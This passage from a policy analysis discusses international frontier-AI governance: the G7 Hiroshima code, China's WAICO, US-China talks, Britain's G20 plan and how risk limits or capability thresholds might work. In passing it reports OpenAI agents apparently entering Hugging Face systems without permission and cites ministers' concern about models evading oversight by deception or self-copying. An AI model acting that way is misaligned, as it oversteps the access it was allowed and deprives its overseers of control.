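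Chinese officials have said little in public about the Hiroshima process. Neither Xinhua's report on the founding of WAICO nor its earlier one, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions the G7. Guterres made the sharpest remark at the Shanghai conference, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

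Smaller countries can join both the Friends Group and WAICO. Vietnam joined the Friends Group in December 2024 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *News & Updates*) and signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). The two offer fairly similar benefits. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and the Friends Group's partners promised courses and internships. WAICO's stated aim of "beneficial, safe and fair" AI sets no more of a limit on risk than the G7's "safe, secure and trustworthy".

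China is absent from the G7's work but has publicly acknowledged the danger. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The G7's digital ministers had left loss of control out of their joint declaration in May.

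### Texts that China, the United States and the EU have all approved

Several international texts on AI have the backing of all three:

- the G20 AI Principles of June 2019, which draw on the OECD's principles from the month before;
- the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain;
- two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China, which the Assembly adopted without a vote (the EU has no vote there, but its member states do);
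- the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

The Bletchley Declaration goes furthest on frontier AI. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and they named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. China signed it two days after the G7 leaders issued their code, so China and the G7 described much the same dangers in the same week.

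At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. The United States signed that statement, but China did not. China has agreed with the others that a catastrophe is possible, but it has not joined them in trying to identify the point at which a developer should stop.

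### Should a small group go first?

Kishida argued for starting with friendly countries. He promised to lead the writing of global rules through a framework of "like-minded nations", according to KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024). Japan still takes this view. In October 2026, its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the other G7 ministers that Japan would use the Friends Group to share the G7's values around the world.

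This plan has some precedent. The OECD's members wrote their AI principles in May 2019, and within a month the G20, including China, had adopted principles based on them. Canada's prime minister has suggested the Financial Stability Board as a model for AI. The board grew out of a forum that the G7 created in 1999, and China joined when the G20 enlarged the forum in 2009.

Neither precedent quite fits an agreement to limit risk. The 2019 principles were easy to accept because they did not require anyone to hold back a product. The financial forum took a decade to admit China, and did so only after a banking crisis showed that the G7 could not manage the problem alone. It would be a poor plan to wait for an equivalent AI crisis before bringing China in.

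Shared institutions have not made agreement easy either. In September 2026 the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Within weeks it declined to join the French group, through which it would have exchanged similar information with six allies. Trust can't have been the deciding factor. The United States may have preferred a channel between two governments because it is simpler to control than a standing group of seven.

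Xi and Guterres argue for including everyone mainly on grounds of fairness. President Trump's remarks suggest a more practical reason to include China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a G7 limit slowed American companies while Chinese companies carried on, a president with that priority would have a reason to abandon it. People in the G7 countries would also still be exposed to whatever Chinese developers released.

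If ten dams above a town each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in a given year, the chance that at least one will collapse is about 1 in 100. If nine of them are in countries that agree to cut each dam's chance to 1 in 10,000, and the tenth is in a country that does not, the town's risk falls to about 1 in 530. The tenth dam then accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, but the town is much safer than it was.

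That gain depends on the tenth country not building more dams. If the stricter rules made electricity so expensive that customers turned to the tenth country, and it built eight more dams to the old standard, nearly all of the improvement would disappear. So exposure to risk from China is not by itself a reason to wait for China, but competition could be, depending on how much business or power countries would lose by accepting a limit.

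China's absence is probably only a modest problem for safeguards against biological weapons. Filters may annoy some medical researchers, but hardly any company relies on income from helping people build pathogens, and China would suffer from an epidemic too. China's absence matters more for cyber capabilities, because the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable to its own government. The same is true of models that can speed up AI research. The United States is unlikely to hold back developers of either kind of model for long without some assurance that China will restrain its own.

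The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models is only partly a counterexample. The administration placed a real burden on an American company without asking China for anything in return. But it aimed to keep the models away from foreigners, as a government trying to win a race would also do.

The G7 could agree without China on tests, incident reports and perhaps a limit on AI help with biological weapons, and most of today's frontier developers are American in any case. But a G7 limit on cyber capabilities and automated AI research would probably last only if China accepted something similar, even in a separate agreement.

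### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At the time, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The two governments announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, presents both statements. Both describe talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

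Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This overlaps with the first action in the G7 code. Ten days later, after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue in November.

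The incident channel is the most practical part, but it still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the trigger to be more serious, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

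The actions of OpenAI's agents in July would have met Triolo's test if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, but they might not have met Chan's. Neither test limits risk, since a country can promise to report incidents without doing more to prevent them. Reporting could still reduce the harm, and a definition of an incident that Washington and Beijing could both accept would be useful to the G7, whose code does not define the term.

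The dialogue is unlikely to replace the code. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. China could probably accept much of the code's list of risks to test for, including weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. It would be less likely to accept another item on the list, "threats to democratic values".

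Europeans could benefit from anything in the dialogue that makes American and Chinese models safer, but they have no seat in it and no right to see what the two sides exchange. If the two governments agreed on a limit, Europe would be affected by it without having had a say.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027.

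Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported his account, in which small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice. He thus offers a compromise on when to involve China, in which a few countries would draft the principles within a forum that already includes it.

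On 30 November he gave British MPs four principles for the agreement. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying an analysis by Politico, lists them:

1. humans must keep control of AI;
2. laboratories must be open about what they discover;
3. someone independent must verify how developers manage risk;
4. the technology's benefits should be as large as possible.

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposal the Manchester Compact and says it also includes incident reporting. Much of the proposal could be taken directly from the G7 code, which already covers external testing, transparency and the sharing of incident information. Independent verification would go further than the code, because the OECD does not check developers' reports. Burnham has not said what level of risk would be unacceptable.

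Verification would also need cooperation from AI companies, which Britain does not always get. According to El Balad, Burnham has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to develop international standards with industry. But Reuters noted reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (*UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, The Business Times).

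The G20 works by consensus, like the G7, so Burnham needs both the United States and China to agree. Enikos reports that some British officials see two stages. The first would be technical standards, many already under discussion, that companies could largely oversee themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One Labour MP called the approach a mess and complained that neither government had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

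The timetable is also a problem, because the summit is planned for November 2027, which Burnham told MPs would be too late to agree on safeguards. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit in December 2026, where AI is not expected to have its own session. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects detailed talks only in 2027.

Britain will succeed the United States as chair of the G20 in 2027 and of the G7 in 2028. It could therefore settle for what China will accept in Manchester, perhaps common tests and incident reports, and take the harder questions to the G7 a year later. During 2027, however, the Americans will decide what the G7 discusses, and they could leave frontier AI to Burnham's talks or use those talks as a reason to do nothing in the G7.

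## What an agreed limit on risk would need

Governments can easily agree that developers should not take unacceptable risks, whether they next discuss frontier AI in the G7, in Manchester or in talks between Washington and Beijing. But Alder and Birch, the two invented companies with identical models, could both accept that principle and still reach opposite decisions about release, so a limit would need more detail to settle their case.

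### The six parts of a limit

Aviation engineers already work with a limit of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows "failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing" no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 30 million hours a year and, at the maximum allowed rate, have one such failure about every 33 years. People can disagree about whether that is safe enough, but the limit gives them a specific rate to debate.

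A limit on frontier AI would need six parts:

1. a defined harm, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help;
2. a severity, such as at least 1,000 deaths;
3. a probability over a stated period, or a capability threshold that stands in for it;
4. a rule for adding up the risk from different developers;
5. an evaluator, who decides whether a developer is within the limit;
6. a required response when it is not.

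The table checks the Hiroshima texts and reports for each part.

| Part | Code of conduct | Reporting framework and reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Seven kinds of risk to test for | Some developers name the dangerous abilities they track | Partial |
| Severity | A chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", but no level at which to stop | Version 2.0 suggests severity thresholds without setting any | Partial |
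| Probability or capability threshold | None | Capability thresholds in three of the four leading reports of April 2025, probabilities in none | Partial |
| Adding up | None | None | Missing |
| Evaluator | Outside testers, on terms the developer chooses | The OECD publishes reports without verifying them | Partial |
| Response | "Appropriate mitigation", and a passage on risks that are "not acceptable" | Each company's own rule, if it has one | Partial |

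Even the partial entries would need more work before they could serve as limits. The G7's code, for instance, lists "offensive cyber capabilities", which are skills rather than harms. A limit would have to apply to the harm people cause with them, and governments would have to choose whether to measure that harm in deaths, money lost or hours without electricity.

### Ten developers within their limits

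The figures in this example are illustrative and don't estimate any real company's risk. Suppose the G7 requires every developer to keep the yearly chance that its models contribute to a mass-casualty event (one that kills at least 1,000 people) below 1 in 10,000, and ten developers operate just inside that limit.

Each developer has a 0.9999 chance of getting through a year without such an event. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9999^10, or about 0.999. The chance of at least one event is therefore about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 per cent over ten years. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*), where *p* is each developer's yearly chance, *n* the number of developers and *t* the number of years.

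The risks would probably not be independent, since one trick might get past several companies' filters at once. Even so, if each developer's figure is right, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 1 in 1,000. Shared weaknesses would make several disasters in the same year more likely.

Governments would first have to decide whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If each developer were allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would grow as companies entered the market, reaching about 1 in 500 with 20 developers. If 1 in 10,000 were the limit for all of them together, ten developers would have to keep to about 1 in 100,000 each. Every newcomer would shrink the others' shares, which would give established companies a new reason to keep competitors out.

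A total also has to be divided among developers. Equal shares would favour small developers, while shares based on use would favour the largest. Governments could auction the shares, as they do with radio frequencies, but the richest companies would probably buy the most risk. If each country received a share instead, the United States would want a large one because it has most of the developers. A Chinese developer outside the agreement that ran a risk of 1 in 10,000 would use up the entire total.

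The hardest choice may be how to count a risk that companies share. Suppose that a terrorist would get the same help from Alder's model as from Birch's, and that the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 whether one or both models are on sale. If Alder withdrew its model, the terrorist would use Birch's, and vice versa, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. The reported total is then zero, although the public faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. If both companies report the full risk instead, the total is 1 in 5,000, which counts the same attack twice. Companies would have to measure their risk against a common baseline, such as a world without frontier models, and somebody with access to all the figures would have to remove the double counting.

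To make such a sum possible, a developer's report would have to contain:

- the event it is estimating, with a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage;
- the models it covers, including internal ones and older ones still in circulation;
- a yearly probability, with a low and a high estimate as well as a central one;
- the baseline for comparison;
- how often its safeguards fail in tests, and how many attempts it expects an attacker to make;
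- an outside evaluator's own estimate.

The low and high estimates matter because they show how uncertain the total is. If each of the ten figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anything from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 a year. A government that had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 could not tell whether developers were meeting it.

### What became of the Seoul promises

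The closest precedents date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies and governments made separate promises about thresholds.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes well beyond the Hiroshima code. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would also take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. If it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

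That is a clear response, but the companies chose the thresholds themselves, and the text has no rule for adding up their risks. The companies were to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker that found six companies had fully met the commitments by then, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

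Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found published policies from twelve developers. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. The twelve developers included Meta and xAI, which have never filed a Hiroshima report, but not Mistral AI or Zhipu AI, which had signed in Seoul.

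Some of the promises have since weakened. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised Anthropic for a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of its policy. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also noted that the leading American developers' policies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The Seoul text allowed companies to make changes as long as they published and explained them.

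The ministers' promise to identify thresholds for severe risk could have mattered more, because those thresholds would have been shared. All seven G7 countries and the EU joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex (2024) reported.

The ministers named two kinds of dangerous ability. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit, but no common thresholds seem to have followed. The Trump administration took office three weeks before that summit.

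The OECD did the most to follow up. In the summer and autumn of 2024, it held a public consultation with 45 participants and helped run a survey of 166 experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the results. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They disagreed most with letting AI companies alone set them (−1.43), which is roughly what happens under both the Hiroshima code and the EU Code of Practice. Letting governments alone set them scored −0.42.

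The experts were less sure that thresholds should be quantitative, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They preferred different thresholds for different harms to a single threshold for unacceptable risk, which scored −0.67. One participant in the consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

The survey is useful for learning what experts think, but it is weak evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable and that many respondents came from the OECD's own network. The paper did not recommend a particular threshold. Its most visible successor in the Hiroshima process is the OECD's question in version 2.0 about how a developer defines unreasonable risk, which a company can answer without giving a threshold.

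### Proposals since 2025

At the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with experts from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned against copying those industries too closely, because frontier models keep changing, serve many purposes and have a short record of accidents. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds. The organisers left open how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what should happen when a company crosses a threshold. The OECD could work on the first two questions, but governments would have to decide the third.

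The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, made recommendations for the Paris summit in *AI risk thresholds*. It proposed that governments set interim limits and keep revising them, arguing that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting. To follow this advice, the G7 would have to publish a provisional limit and a date for reviewing it, and the OECD would have to collect estimates and incident reports for the review.

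In its advice to companies, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The OECD could take up this idea and ask every frontier developer to state the level of risk that its capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

The G7 ministers are considering common assessment methods, according to Jiji Press. These methods could provide the tests for a limit on risk. Governments would still have to choose whether to set a numerical limit, agree on capability thresholds, or ask for comparable reports and leave the limit open.

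### A numerical limit

Risk can be added up across developers only if it is expressed as a number. A G7 limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, per developer or in total, would apply equally to a company that relies on filters and one that restricts its customers, and it would cover new kinds of danger that no capability test yet tests for. Governments would also have to admit how much risk they accept.

Nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well, and experience will not help for a very long time. If ten developers each ran a 3 per cent yearly risk of causing a mass-casualty event, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of ten years passing without one. To rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 per developer with 95 per cent confidence, the ten would have to go about 3,000 years without an event.

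Developers therefore have to estimate the risk by breaking a disaster into steps, much as engineers do for an aircraft. Alder might assume, again with invented figures, that five people a year will seriously try to start an epidemic with its model and that each has a 64 per cent chance of getting past the filter in 50 attempts. It might then assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of success in the laboratory, and a 1 in 10 chance that the resulting outbreak kills 1,000 people. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,100. If Birch thinks success in the laboratory is ten times less likely, its estimate for the same model is about 1 in 31,000. The limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between the two, so Alder would have to hold back a model that Birch could release.

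A red team can measure how often people get past the filter, but nobody can run a proper trial of how often terrorists succeed in the laboratory. That rate has to be estimated, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to choose a lower estimate. Respondents in the OECD survey agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54), almost as strongly as they agreed that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds.

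A numerical limit on risk could still be useful even if governments didn't use it to decide each release. They could agree on it as an aim, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would probably keep developers within it. Schuett and colleagues asked about a version of this idea, in which capability thresholds would be based on risk thresholds. Respondents from outside the private sector were moderately in favour, at 0.70, while those from the private sector were very slightly against, at −0.08.

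The United States would have to let other governments help set a limit for American companies, and act when a company exceeded it. Trump's June 2026 order rules out turning its testing process into a mandatory licence, so a binding limit would need a change of policy and probably a new law. The EU would have to stop letting each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and would have to defend a single figure in court if a company challenged it. Both would also have to tell voters that they had accepted, say, a 1 per cent chance over ten years of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which would be politically difficult even if the true figure today is higher.

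### Shared capability thresholds

Agreement on capability thresholds would start from what companies already do. METR found that their policies most often covered assistance with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The companies' Hiroshima reports left out much of the detail, but their policies contain definitions that negotiators could compare. The table gives one weapons threshold from each of four developers, as METR quoted them in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR quoted.

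| Company | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | People or groups with low to medium resources | A threat of the same four kinds, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
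| Microsoft (High) | People with a scientific or technical education, or experts | A known threat, or for experts a new one | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | A known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |

These definitions are close enough to negotiate over. A model that gave a biology graduate substantial help with a known pathogen would probably come near all four thresholds. The baselines matter because, if a company compares its new model with others on the market, each generation can look harmless beside the last even as the risk grows. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's prevents this.

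Governments might agree to make safeguards compulsory once a model lets a beginner plan five of the ten stages in making a pathogen. Alder's and Birch's models each let a beginner plan six, so both would need safeguards. Governments would also have to agree on how good the safeguards must be. They might require that outside testers get past a filter in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Someone who tried 50 times would then have at most about a 5 per cent chance of getting past it, compared with 64 per cent at present. Neither company could release its model until it had improved its filter.

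This would settle the dispute between Alder and Birch without anyone estimating the yearly chance of an epidemic. But it would leave that chance unlimited. Twenty developers could all meet the standard and together create about twice the risk of ten, and governments would not know how large the risk was in either case. At the Paris session, several participants said it was difficult to translate between levels of capability and levels of risk. A threshold set by guesswork could be far too strict or far too loose.

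Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. METR found that only seven of the twelve policies included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluation. A common threshold would need common rules on how hard testers must try to draw out those abilities.

The United States would find it easiest to agree to a limit on biological capabilities. Its evaluators already test models for these, so its main concession would be to impose requirements on a company whose model exceeded the limit. For cyber capabilities, the administration would have to share its classified threshold with allies, agree with them on a second threshold for joint use, or leave the subject out of the agreement.

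The EU would have less to change, because its Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, already requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Commission would have to set a tier and a standard of safeguards for all developers, instead of accepting each developer's choice. It would also have to trust some test results from American agencies. Its lawyers might worry that a company would use a loose G7 threshold to argue that it had complied with European law.

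### Comparable disclosure without a limit

Governments could instead ask every frontier developer for the same figures and postpone the argument about how much risk is too much. They could start soon, since the OECD already has a questionnaire and a public register, both of which the United States praised in May 2026. American companies are also getting used to documenting such information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Governments would need this information to set any eventual limit and to check whether companies kept to it.

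Estimates are of little use for comparison if each company chooses its own assumptions. Alder would report a yearly chance of 1 in 3,100 and Birch 1 in 31,000 for identical models, so a customer might sensibly buy from Birch. Alder would then lose business because its estimate was more cautious. Bogen and colleagues already found the first reports hard to compare, and optional estimates could make comparison even harder.

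In a stress test, bank supervisors give every bank the same hypothetical recession and compare the losses. The OECD could make AI companies' risk estimates easier to compare in a similar way. It could publish a description of a standard attacker, including their education, budget and number of attempts, and ask each company how far that attacker would get. Even if the resulting probabilities were all wrong, they would be wrong in the same way, so readers could at least see which company's safeguards were weaker.

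Disclosure alone does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could report a yearly risk of 1 in 100, signed by an outside evaluator, and release the model the same day. Publicity works best on companies that care about their reputation with readers of OECD reports, and the most permissive developer may never file one. People exposed to the risk are better off knowing about it, but they also need someone with the authority to reduce it.

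The United States would have to accept more detailed questions for American companies and outside checks on at least some of the answers, though it could keep classified results out of the reports. It would also have to persuade Meta and xAI to take part, or accept a total that excludes them. The European Commission would have to decide how much of the confidential reports it receives on each model could appear in a public report, but the EU would not need to change its law. The Commission would also want a sentence stating that a G7 report does not replace any duty under the AI Act.

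If governments postpone the limit, they may never return to it. A G7 text could reduce that risk by setting a date for a first proposal and naming who must draft it. The Seoul ministers set a deadline but did not make anyone in particular responsible for meeting it.
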